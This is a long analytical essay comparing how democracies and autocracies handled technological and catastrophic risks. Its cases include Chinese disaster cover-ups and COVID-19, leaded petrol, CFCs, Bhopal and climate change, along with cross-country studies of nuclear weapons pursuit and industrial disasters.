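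In December 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an inquiry into the Wenzhou train collision that blamed a badly designed signalling system and the railway ministry's failure to check it properly. It held 54 people responsible. The ministry had both run and regulated the trains, much like the Soviet ministry that designed Chernobyl's reactors. The Chinese government abolished the railway ministry in 2013.

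The most harmful concealment at Tianjin came before the accident. On 12 August 2015, a chemical warehouse exploded at the city's port. The warehouse's owners had used bribes and connections to get their permits and were storing about 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate much closer to homes than the rules allowed. The first firefighters did not know what was burning, and most of the dead were firefighters. Videos of the explosion spread at once. Censors deleted posts and punished about 50 websites, but reporters still exposed the hidden owners. Courts later convicted 49 people, including officials who had helped the company.

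### The first weeks of COVID-19

An epidemic is easier to hide than an explosion because at first only doctors can see it. On 31 December 2019, officials in Wuhan announced 27 cases of an unexplained pneumonia. The next day the police said they had punished eight people for spreading rumours. They later reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned his colleagues and who died of the disease in February. The city reported no new cases for most of the first half of January, while local politicians held their annual meetings.

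After SARS, China's central government invested $850 million in public health systems designed to stop another cover-up, according to Foreign Affairs. One of these systems let hospitals report unusual cases directly to Beijing, but Wuhan's officials insisted that hospitals report to them first.

The central government also suppressed information. On 3 January the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, released the virus's genome on 11 January anyway, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". On 14 January the head of the commission told provincial officials in a closed meeting that the virus might be spreading between people, according to documents that the Associated Press obtained. The public was told six days later. Xi Jinping, the party leader,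 has said that he gave instructions about the outbreak on 7 January, so it is hard to accept the usual excuse that the central government did not know about it during the two weeks before the public was told.

In a 2020 study in *Nature*, Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated that China would have had 66 percent fewer cases by the end of February if it had started its restrictions a week earlier, and 95 percent fewer if it had started three weeks earlier. These figures come from a model and depend on the assumption that the government would have acted as soon as it knew.

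Democracies had the information from late January, but many were slow to act on it. On 7 February, President Trump privately told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was much deadlier than flu, while telling Americans that it was under control. American scientists could publicly contradict their government, which Li Wenliang could not do in Wuhan, but most Western governments still waited until March to impose serious restrictions.

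Nobody has established whether the virus first infected people through animals or through a laboratory accident, so its origin is not evidence for or against Chinese risk-taking.

### Which governments had fewer COVID-19 deaths?

Autocracies did better in early comparisons. Gabriel Cepaluni, Michael Dorsch and Réka Branyiczki found in 2020 that more democratic countries had more deaths per person in the first months of the pandemic. Yusuke Narita and Ayumi Sudo argued in 2021 that democracy itself had caused more deaths. Both studies relied on official counts, which governments can falsify or fail to collect.

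Excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes minus the number that would normally have occurred, is harder to manipulate than official COVID-19 death counts. Suppose a democracy has 1,000 excess deaths per million people and reports 900 of them as COVID-19, while an autocracy has 1,500 and reports 500. The democracy would report almost twice as many deaths, although the autocracy's true toll is 50 percent higher. Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper found in 2022 that the gap between excess and official deaths was wider in more autocratic countries. In the same year, Vageesh Jain, Jonathan Clarke and Thomas Beaney found that stronger democracies tended to have lower excess mortality.

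These later results are not conclusive either. Many poor autocracies do not publish enough death records for anyone to calculate their excess mortality, so the countries in such studies are not a random sample. The results also depend on how countries are classified. The World Health Organization estimated that India had 4.7 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about ten times its official COVID-19 toll, though the Indian government disputed the estimate. V-Dem classed India as an electoral autocracy by then, but it was a democracy according to Polity's last published score. Peru, a democracy, had one of the world's highest COVID-19 death rates. In 2021 it corrected its official toll from about 69,000 to more than 180,000.

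The choice of period matters most for China. It locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, then suppressed each new outbreak for almost three years with mass testing, closed borders and sudden citywide lockdowns. Through 2021, its death rate was among the lowest in the world, even on the World Health Organization's estimates of excess deaths. A study ending in 2021 would therefore count China as a great success for concentrated power.

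By 2022 the virus had become so contagious that the zero-Covid policy was failing. In May, Jun Cai and colleagues, most of them at a Shanghai university, published a model in which lifting restrictions without preparation caused about 1.55 million deaths. They recommended vaccinating more old people and stockpiling antiviral drugs. When the head of the World Health Organization called the policy unsustainable that month, censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media. At the end of November, only 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster. Protests broke out in several cities, and on 7 December, at the start of winter, the government dropped most restrictions.

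Hospitals and crematoriums were soon overwhelmed. The government acknowledged about 60,000 deaths in hospitals in the first five weeks. Hong Xiao and colleagues used university obituaries and internet searches to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths in two months among people aged 30 and over, with a range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. Zhejiang province published figures showing that cremations had risen by more than 70 percent in early 2023, then took them down.

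The central estimate is about 1,300 deaths per million people, against roughly 3,500 in the United States over the whole pandemic. So China probably did better than the United States even after its disastrous exit, but worse than New Zealand, a democracy that also shut the virus out. New Zealand vaccinated most of its population before reopening and had almost no excess deaths. Being an island made its task easier, but geography does not explain why China left so many old people without boosters. Scientists had described the danger and the remedy seven months in advance. The obstacle was that Xi had made the existing policy his own, and few officials could safely criticise it.

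### The gene-edited babies

The Chinese state can also act quickly. In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. The authorities ordered an investigation within a day or so and suspended his work the same week. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. A 2020 amendment to the criminal law made implanting a gene-edited human embryo a crime in serious cases, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

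In a less flattering account in Foreign Affairs, He Jiankui received praise at home until foreign outrage forced the government to turn on him, and new laws left loopholes for similar work. A party newspaper did celebrate the births before deleting its article. But officials had little reason to protect him. Investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval and avoided supervision, so the party could punish him without admitting a mistake of its own. His case is a good example of the unilateralist's curse. Several American scientists who knew of his plans had not reported him either.

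### Does censorship make a country forget?

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argue in Foreign Affairs that China is unusually likely to cause a technological catastrophe because censorship has left it with "disaster amnesia". They say that accidents in the United States frighten the public and legislators respond, whereas Chinese censors hide accidents, so the public cannot demand change and keeps trusting new technology. Officials also escape blame. By their estimate, at least a million Chinese people caught HIV in the 1990s by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed reports for years, and many were later promoted.

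In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley adds that hard lessons made Americans warier of technology, and that such lessons do not appear in the Chinese media. Drexel has since repeated the argument for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) still treats China's "deficient safety culture" as a greater danger than any lack of regulation.

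Their evidence about public opinion is thin. They cite a 2022 survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. But 71 percent of Indians agreed, and India's press was much freer than China's. People in fast-growing countries may like new technology because it has recently made them richer.

Engineers and inspectors can learn from accidents even when the public cannot. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed into a town and killed an unknown number of people. Chinese engineers found the fault with some help from American satellite companies, and their rockets then made more than 70 successful launches in a row. The high-speed railway has grown several times over since the Wenzhou crash without another on that scale, which is hard to reconcile with Drexel and Kelley's claim that the reforms did little for safety.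 Dam failures in China fell from hundreds a year at their peak in the early 1970s to a handful a year by the 2000s. MCLC's *Dam collapse that China kept secret* also describes stricter supervision of the country's 87,000 reservoirs.

Coal mining is the best test. Official figures show 6,995 deaths in 2002, or about 4.9 per million tonnes of coal, and 178 in 2021, or about 0.04. The government closed thousands of small mines, mechanised the large ones and set up a separate inspectorate. Some of the improvement may be false. From 2004 Beijing gave each province a ceiling for accidental deaths, and officials who exceeded it risked their promotions. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that suspiciously many provinces reported totals just below their ceilings. But at the 2002 rate, about 20,000 miners would have died producing China's 2021 output. Officials would have had to hide 99 percent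 of those deaths to reach the published figure, which is not believable when almost every miner's family has a phone.

Punishing local officials for accidents gives them reason both to prevent accidents and to hide them. After floods killed more than 300 people in Zhengzhou in 2021, a State Council inquiry found that city officials had concealed or delayed reporting 139 of the dead and missing. In May 2026, an explosion at the Liushenyu coal mine killed 82 people and left two missing, according to Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation* (2026). The county's party chief had inspected the mine a few months earlier, according to Zhang's *In China’s coal country, party chief called to account* (2026). He came under investigation within two weeks of the explosion, and a deputy head of the provincial safety department came under investigation soon after,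 according to Liang's *Chinese safety official investigated over deadly Liushenyu Coal Mine blast* (2026).

Another dam failed on 6 July 2026, at the Liulan reservoir in Guangxi, killing 26 people. The state media outlet People's Daily reported the breach that afternoon in *South China's Guangxi raises flood response to top level after reservoir breach* (2026). An anonymous article on the social network WeChat claimed that a video had shown cracks along the top of the dam a year earlier, and that most of a 73.6 million yuan upgrade had been spent on canals, pumping stations and cosmetic repairs. The article soon disappeared from WeChat, according to Probe International's *Typhoon Maysak exposes decades of neglect after 66-year-old dam collapses* (2026). Three weeks after the breach, the State Council's investigators opened a hotline and asked the public for information about the dam, according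 to Liu's *China turns to public for help in deadly dam collapse probe* (2026).

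## Which catastrophic risks did democracies take in the open?

American newspapers reported the dangers of leaded petrol on their front pages in October 1924, and no censor stopped them. Companies went on selling leaded petrol for ordinary American cars until the end of 1995. Democracies took several of their largest risks by allowing firms to sell a product that millions of people wanted. The harm was often slow and spread over a huge area, and much of it fell on people who could not vote, such as children and foreigners.

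### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, Thomas Midgley's laboratory at General Motors (GM) discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped petrol from "knocking", or burning unevenly in the engine. Scientists warned the company about the compound before sales began, as Kovarik (2005) recounts in *ETHYL*. The chemist Charles Kraus called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger to the public, Midgley replied that the company had considered the problem very seriously but had no experimental data. Sales began in February 1923, and Midgley soon calculated that the company could earn about $36 million a year from them.

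In October 1924, workers making the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within about a week. Others had already died at GM and DuPont factories. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. Thomas Midgley, who had developed the additive at GM, poured it over his hands in front of reporters to persuade them it was safe.

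The US Bureau of Mines then published a study of animals that had breathed exhaust fumes, and called the danger to the public remote. Its contract let GM control the results and the timing of their release. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, objected that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

The government held a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. The first speakers after the officials were from GM and DuPont, according to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). The companies insisted that only lead could stop knocking, but GM had been studying alcohol for this purpose since 1916, Midgley had privately called it "the fuel of the future", and Standard Oil was already selling a petrol and benzene blend that worked as well as lead.

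A committee of seven scientists had about seven months to assess leaded petrol. In *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) found "no good grounds" for a ban. They relied partly on a company test suggesting that 70 percent of the lead stayed in the engine. They also warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and said that research must continue. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a more accurate forecast by the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who said in April 1925 that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens".

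Independent research stopped for about forty years. The industry's own research was run by Robert Kehoe, the medical director of Ethyl, which sold the additive, and the head of a university laboratory in Cincinnati. Kehoe taught that the body copes naturally with lead and that adults are not harmed below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. American health officials now act when a child's level reaches 3.5. Like Fukushima's regulator, the government depended on the industry for its information. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers found behaviour problems in 20 children who had survived lead poisoning. Industry officials offered him research money and, when he refused it, threatened to sue. Most specialists stopped arguing with Kehoe, as they had with Lysenko, although Kehoe's critics risked losing their funding rather than going to prison.

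The challenge came from outside medicine, from the geochemist Clair Patterson. He was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, and found that lead from modern life contaminated everything in his laboratory. In a 1965 paper, he wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere contained 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding, and members of his university's board who worked for oil companies pressed for his dismissal. But he found other money, and samples of Arctic ice confirmed his findings.

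New cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of lead's effects on health, because carmakers met the smog limits in the Clean Air Act of 1970 with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Older cars could have kept burning leaded petrol for years. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, describe how they drafted a rule to reduce the lead content of petrol when both were new to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They got the job because nobody else was available, and were left alone because few colleagues thought they could succeed. A lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid post. The federal health department opposed the rule, partly because its officials thought lead paint was the real problem.

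A campaign group sued the EPA over lead in petrol, and in October 1973 a court gave the agency 30 days to decide whether to act. The EPA issued a rule limiting lead that December. Judges struck it down in January 1975, but a larger panel of the same court restored it in March 1976. Witnesses had predicted that the rule would endanger up to 50 refineries, but only one small, old refinery closed. The share of young American children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood then fell by 98 percent in about two decades. Opportunities to block the rule helped protect a hazard already on sale, but the courts also let a campaign group force a reluctant government to decide.

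Leaded petrol for cars had released more than nine million tonnes of lead by the time the last country stopped selling it in 2021, according to Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. They conclude that at least half the world's people in the 1970s and 1980s had blood lead levels that would trigger action today. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that Americans had lost 824 million IQ points to lead by 2015, or about 2.6 per person. Estimates of deaths are much less certain. *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure* estimates that lead from all sources caused 1.48 million deaths from heart and circulatory disease in 2021, with an uncertainty range from below zero to 3.1 million.

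Autocracies used leaded petrol too, as did almost every country when its use peaked, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. The Soviet Union banned its sale in Moscow, Leningrad and several other places in 1956, 17 years before the EPA's rule. Thomas and Orlova (2001), in *Soviet and Post-Soviet Environmental Management*, thought the Soviet bans had probably worked, but noted the lack of reliable data. In the 1990s Orlova had been more critical of Moscow's repeated bans. "It was a slogan. It never worked," she said in The Moscow Times' *Russia's Undertested Children Face Lead Poisoning Menace*, since drivers could fill up in the suburbs. Russia had never surveyed lead in its people's blood, so nobody could check whether the bans had worked. An American survey did show blood lead falling along with lead in petrol, which helped officials defend the EPA's rule and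 tighten it in the 1980s.

Japan, also a democracy, acted faster than the United States on leaded petrol. In April 1970, Japanese media reported high lead levels in the blood of people living near a busy Tokyo crossing. Others questioned the tests, but the outcry helped make Japan the first country to ban the fuel, according to the Library of Congress (2022).

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930, as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. For more than forty years nobody knew CFCs were dangerous, so selling them was much less reckless than selling leaded petrol.

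In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the first warning about CFCs in *Nature*. The gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, passes it to another oxygen atom, and then reacts with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. Ozone blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

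Manufacturers disputed the theory, but many American shoppers gave up aerosol sprays, and the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Progress then stalled because firms used more CFCs in refrigerators, foam and solvents. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments banned nearly all production.

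The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, whereas the first US federal limit on leaded petrol took about 51. No industry scientist dominated CFC research as Kehoe had dominated research on lead, because university and government scientists did much of the work and could test whether CFCs destroyed ozone with balloons, aircraft and satellites. Less money was at stake, too. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2 percent of its revenue from CFCs and could hope to sell the substitutes. In 1986 it came out in favour of an international limit, which would also bind its foreign competitors. The people most worried about skin cancer from ozone loss were voters in rich countries.

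The Soviet Union signed the treaty too, after obtaining an exception for factories it was already building. China joined in 1991. After 2012, emissions of one banned CFC rose. Foreign instruments exposed the problem, as they had after Chernobyl, and scientists used air monitors in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government then tightened enforcement, and emissions fell.

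### Bhopal

The worst industrial accident in history also happened in a democracy. On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous gas, escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India. An Indian subsidiary of the American firm Union Carbide owned the factory. The gas reached more than half a million people. The state government counted about 3,800 immediate deaths, while Amnesty International estimated that 7,000 to 10,000 people died within three days.

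The danger was publicly known. Union Carbide engineers had listed serious hazards after a 1982 inspection, and a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, published repeated warnings. But the state's labour minister told legislators that the factory was safe. By the night of the leak, staff had switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical stable, and the tower meant to burn off escaping gas was out of service. Union Carbide has always blamed a saboteur, but that would not explain why the safety systems were not working. As the injured arrived, a company doctor told the hospital that the gas was only an irritant.

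Bhopal's victims could vote, unlike the Marshall Islanders or Ireland's famine victims, but this did not protect them. Most were poor and lived in settlements beside the factory. The governing party won a large majority in the state election three months after the leak. Union Carbide paid $470 million in 1989, less than $1,000 for each person in the gas's path. Indian courts did not convict seven surviving local managers until 2010.

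Americans quickly learned from the accident because Union Carbide made the same chemical in West Virginia. A smaller leak there in August 1985 sent more than 100 people to hospital, and Congress then passed a law requiring factories to tell their neighbours which dangerous chemicals they kept.

### Fossil fuels

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a country's contribution to global warming depends mainly on its total past emissions. These shares are approximate and come from Our World in Data's figures up to 2023:

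| | Share of all emissions since 1750 | Share of emissions in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% | 13% |
| European Union | 17% | 7% |
| China | 15% | 32% |
| Russia | 7% | 5% |
| India | 4% | 8% |

Countries that are now democracies produced most historical emissions, though they industrialised first and some were autocracies at the time. China now emits more than twice as much as the United States.

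Oil companies understood the danger of global warming early. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared Exxon scientists' forecasts from 1977 to 2003 with later temperatures and found 63 to 83 percent of them accurate. Exxon spent much of that period publicly casting doubt on climate science, but it never controlled the research as Kehoe had. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers published a warning about carbon dioxide in 1965, and the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that warming had begun.

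Voters have often rejected measures to limit warming. Washington State turned down carbon taxes in referendums in 2016 and 2018, and the French government cancelled a rise in fuel tax in December 2018 after weeks of protests by the "yellow vests". In 2024, however, Washington's voters kept a cap on emissions that their legislators had passed. Many of the people whom warming will harm most could not vote in any of these decisions because they are not yet born or live in poorer countries.

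### Would autocracies protect the environment better?

Some writers have concluded that democracy cannot cope with slow dangers. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974) that people would not accept the sacrifices needed, and that authoritarian governments might have to impose them. In *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007), David Shearman and Joseph Wayne Smith proposed rule by trained experts. All three writers assume, as Olson does in his theory, that a secure ruler is free to think about the distant future.

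China provides the best evidence for this view. Research in Shanghai showed that leaded petrol was poisoning children, and the government went from a trial phase-out there in 1997 to a national ban in July 2000, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*. Fine-particle air pollution in China fell by about 40 percent between 2013 and 2021. In both cases the government started fairly late and could copy methods developed elsewhere. The campaign against smog also followed a public outcry, which the American embassy had encouraged by publishing its own pollution readings.

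The Soviet record is much worse. The Aral Sea was the world's fourth-largest lake in 1960. Soviet planners diverted its two rivers to irrigate cotton, and by 2007 it had shrunk to about a tenth of its original area. Specialists had predicted that the sea would shrink, and officials accepted this because they judged the cotton to be worth more than the fish. They gave much less thought to the salt and pesticides that blew off the dry seabed onto nearby villages. The fishing industry, which had caught more than 40,000 tonnes a year, had collapsed by the early 1980s, but the Soviet press could not discuss the disaster freely until later in the decade. In 2001 the falling water joined Vozrozhdeniye Island, a former biological weapons test site, to the mainland.

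A dictator's order also achieves little if nobody enforces it. The Soviet Union passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but it had little effect, according to EBSCO's *Soviet Union Adopts Measures to Reduce Air Pollution*. *Environmental Problems under Socialism* reports that children in Upper Silesia, an industrial region of Poland, had five times as much lead in their blood as children in Western European cities. Outsiders learned the extent of such damage only after communist rule ended. Heilbroner may be right that autocrats can impose sacrifices, but Soviet leaders used that power to dry up much of the Aral Sea to grow cotton.

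### Luke Kemp's "agents of doom"

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks comparing regimes overlooks who is responsible. His essay "Agents of Doom", as quoted by his research centre, CSER, blames nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all on "secretive, unchecked, power". In an interview for Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he names the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) traces the problem back 5,000 years, to the first states. Kemp argues that hierarchies held together by violence reward ruthless people, whose struggles for status make their societies fragile.

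His remedy is more democracy than any country now has. According to Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame*, he proposes that randomly chosen citizens hear from experts and then make the important decisions, that polluters pay for the damage they cause, and that nobody own more than $10 million. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) also argues that because nobody knows which moral theory is correct, a small group with unusual values should not decide which risks everyone else must run.

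Kemp's description fits the secret American and Soviet nuclear and biological programmes. It only partly fits leaded petrol. A few companies hid what they knew about alternatives and controlled the research for decades, much as he would expect. But the dispute began in public, elected officials lifted the early bans, and drivers liked the extra power. CFCs fit even less well, because for forty years their makers did not know they were dangerous.

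Fossil fuels are the hardest case for him. Oil companies have misled the public, and so have partly shaped voters' opinions. But people also want cheap petrol and warm houses for their own reasons, and would still want them if oil executives lost their power. The French protesters were objecting to a tax they could not easily afford.

Kemp has suggested that a jury of 100 Americans would "almost certainly" have refused to allow the first atomic test in 1945 if they had known that it might ignite the atmosphere. This is impossible to check. In August 1945, 85 percent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of using the bomb on Japan, but the test had already succeeded by then, and nobody had asked them about the risk to the atmosphere.

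Real citizens' assemblies offer better evidence. In 2017, 80 percent of the members of an Irish assembly said they would pay higher taxes on activities that produce a lot of carbon. After the yellow vest protests, 150 randomly chosen French citizens spent months studying how to cut emissions fairly. They made 149 proposals, including strict rules on insulating homes, but left out a carbon tax. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter" but then dropped or weakened many.

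## What do studies of many countries find?

Political scientists and economists try to avoid the bias in lists of famous disasters by counting the same thing in every country over several decades. Technological catastrophes are too rare to study this way, so they have instead studied attempts to build nuclear weapons, ordinary accidents, deaths in natural disasters, false statistics and long-term policy.

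### Who tries to build a nuclear weapon?

For years, most researchers thought that democracy had little effect on whether a country sought nuclear weapons. In 2004, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way compared countries' Polity scores with their nuclear programmes and found no clear effect. In 2007, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke used their own list of programmes and found a negligible effect. Matthew Kroenig found more proliferation among democracies, and suggested that elected leaders may face pressure from voters who want a bomb.

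*Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014), in which Way revised his earlier view, found that personalist autocracies were substantially more likely than other regimes to pursue nuclear weapons. Earlier studies had pooled all autocracies, which hid the difference.

They argue that a dictator who fears a coup has reason to prefer a nuclear programme to a strong army, because a strong army gives his generals the means to overthrow him, whereas a nuclear programme puts military power in the hands of scientists. A bomb would also deter foreign governments that want to remove him, and he has no party or cabinet strong enough to veto the expense.

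A draft of the same article, Way and Weeks (2012), gives results for 1946 to 2009. For the years up to 1999, Way and Weeks scored each autocracy on eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. Stalin and Mao count as personalist by this measure, but Khrushchev does not. Personalist regimes spent 7 percent of their years pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 2.1 percent for all other regimes, according to Singh and Way's dates. The figures are 5.4 and 2.7 percent according to Jo and Gartzke's dates.

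The study adjusted for each country's land borders, military and industrial strength, and income, because personalist regimes might be in more dangerous regions or have more resources. After these adjustments, among countries with economies large enough to support a programme, the odds of pursuing a weapon were 4.95 times as high under personalist rule using Singh and Way's dates, and 6.11 times as high using Jo and Gartzke's. If another regime had a 2 percent chance of pursuing a weapon in a given year, the smaller figure would imply a chance of about 9 percent for a personalist regime.

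The result held when Way and Weeks replaced land borders with measures of military rivalry, compared each country only with itself at other times, or dropped North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Libya. Other autocracies did not differ significantly from democracies. But the draft does not control for alliances. American protection reduced many democracies' need for their own bomb, and Soviet protection did the same for the party regimes of Eastern Europe, so alliances could explain part of the pattern. Way and Weeks reply that regime type helps to determine a country's alliances, in which case controlling for them would hide part of the effect of regime type.

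Counting years of pursuit also exaggerates the ambitions of regimes that struggle to build a bomb. Libya tried from 1970 to 2003 without success, while France needed about six years. Way and Weeks therefore looked separately at the decision to start. A personalist regime without a programme was 2.4 to 3.2 times as likely as another regime to begin one in any given year, depending on the model. However, Singh and Way's list has only 17 such starts, and Jo and Gartzke's has 15. In the simplest model with 17 starts, the ratio is 2.49, and its standard error implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.9 to 6.7. Personalist rulers were probably keener to start a programme, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

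### The democracies that built the bomb

Democracies still make up half the countries that have built nuclear weapons. The dates below are Singh and Way's updated ones, except for the start of the American programme.

| Country | Pursuit began | Had a weapon | Government when pursuit began |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Democracy |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Stalin's personal dictatorship |
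| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Democracy |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | Democracy |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | Mao's personal dictatorship |
| Israel | 1958 | 1969 | Democracy |
| India | 1964 | 1988 | Democracy |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 1987 | In transition from military rule |
| South Africa | 1974 | 1979 | Elections for white citizens only |
| North Korea | 1980 | 2006 | Kim Il-sung's personal dictatorship |

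The United States built the first nuclear bomb and is the only country to have used one in war. It does not appear in Way and Weeks's main analysis, which starts in 1946 and drops each country once it has a weapon. When they also counted years of possession, personalist regimes still stood out.

Five of the 17 nuclear weapons programmes on Singh and Way's list began in democracies: Britain, France, Israel, India and Australia, which later abandoned its programme. All five began before 1970, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. None of the nine programmes since then began in a stable democracy. Way and Weeks cite research suggesting that democracies keep their promises under the treaty more reliably, which may be part of the reason. Argentina and Brazil started programmes in 1978 under non-personalist military regimes, so rule by committee does not always prevent a programme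 either.

These studies measure whether a country sought nuclear weapons, not how many it built. A year of Libya's failed programme counts as much as a year of Britain's successful one. The studies therefore don't capture the danger from the more than 30,000 warheads that the United States had in the mid-1960s. Personalist dictators seem more inclined than other rulers to seek nuclear weapons, but democracies have created a large share of the nuclear risk the world faces.

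### Why many dictators failed to build one

In 2012 the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven countries that had launched dedicated nuclear weapons programmes before 1970. All seven built a bomb, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded, taking about 17 years. Hymans blames the later programmes' poor record on rulers who run the state as their private property and interfere with their scientists.

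Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, found too little supervision rather than too much. In Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), she describes Libyan staff who stayed away from work because of the commute or because they had second jobs. The heads of the Iraqi programme hid major failures and delays from Saddam Hussein. He realised they were not telling him everything, but he had weakened the state so much that nobody could audit the scientists.

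Saddam's problem was a version of the dictator's dilemma, and it probably made the world safer, because his scientists were hiding their failure to build a bomb. Even so, Iraq was close to a major breakthrough when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its programme. Stalin's scientists built a bomb in only about four years. Stalin dominated the Soviet state as completely as Saddam dominated Iraq, but he kept a large working bureaucracy. A personalist ruler is therefore most dangerous in this respect when he can ignore his institutions but has not wrecked them.

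A leader's past may matter as well as the political system. Arms Control Wonk (2015), a blog on weapons policy, summarises a study in which leaders who had taken part in a rebellion were five times as likely to pursue nuclear weapons as similar leaders who had not. Mao was both a former rebel and a personalist dictator, so his programme fits either explanation. If rebels want the bomb because of their experiences, some of the effect that Way and Weeks attribute to personalist rule may come from the sort of person who wins power by force.

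### Corruption, business and accidents

No comparable study of many countries isolates the effect of democracy on technological accidents. The closest research is about corruption. An official who takes bribes may license an unqualified pilot or an unsafe factory, and may favour new construction, where bribes are easy to collect, over maintenance. *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters* (Yamamura 2011), the working paper version of a 2013 journal article, tests this idea on 86 countries between 1984 and 2008.

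Countries in the study averaged 1.7 technological disasters a year. More than half of the yearly totals were zero, and the highest was 71. Yamamura compared these totals with a corruption score from 0 to 6, compiled by a firm that assesses risks for investors. In the main estimates, each point towards less corruption was associated with roughly 10 to 16 percent fewer disasters.

Something else could cause both corruption and accidents. Yamamura tried to address this by predicting each country's corruption from its legal tradition and its share of Catholics, and using the prediction instead of the actual score. The apparent effect rose to between 33 and 49 percent per point. But this method works only if French law and Catholicism affect accidents solely through corruption, and they could easily also affect accidents through schooling or the way courts treat negligent firms.

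The main equation in the working paper controls for income, population, trade, industry and the size of government, but includes no measure of democracy. Corruption is a poor substitute for that measure. China, India and Nigeria had by far the most disasters, and India was a democracy by most measures throughout the period. Singapore is an autocracy with very little corruption. The study is decent evidence that honest inspectors prevent accidents, but both democracies and autocracies can have them.

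*Pro-Market Policies and Major Industrial Disasters* (Blanton and Peksen, 2018) links disasters to pro-business policy rather than bribery. Across 127 countries from 1981 to 2011, it found more major industrial disasters where regulation was friendlier to business and the economy was more open to foreign trade and capital. The history of leaded petrol fits this result well, but Bhopal does not, because the Indian government of 1984 controlled private business tightly. Pro-market policy is also different from democracy, since Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile adopted many pro-market policies.

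Yamamura's totals come from EM-DAT, a database that researchers in Belgium compile from reports by UN agencies, aid organisations, insurers and the press. An event is included if, for example, at least ten people died. Most of its technological disasters are transport accidents, such as shipwrecks and bus crashes, and in a simple count a bus crash that kills ten people counts the same as Bhopal.

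Such a database also misses accidents that governments hide, as the Soviet government hid the one at Sverdlovsk. If corrupt governments hide more of their accidents, corruption does more harm than Yamamura estimates. Gaps in reporting could instead inflate Blanton and Peksen's result. Open economies attract foreign journalists and insurers, so some of their extra disasters may be ones that would have gone unreported in a closed economy.

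### Deaths in natural disasters

Governments can't choose when earthquakes happen, so earthquake deaths are a fairer test of how well they prepare and respond. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, Kahn (2005) examined deaths in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had as many natural disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies also had fewer deaths, much as one would expect from Amartya Sen's argument about famine.

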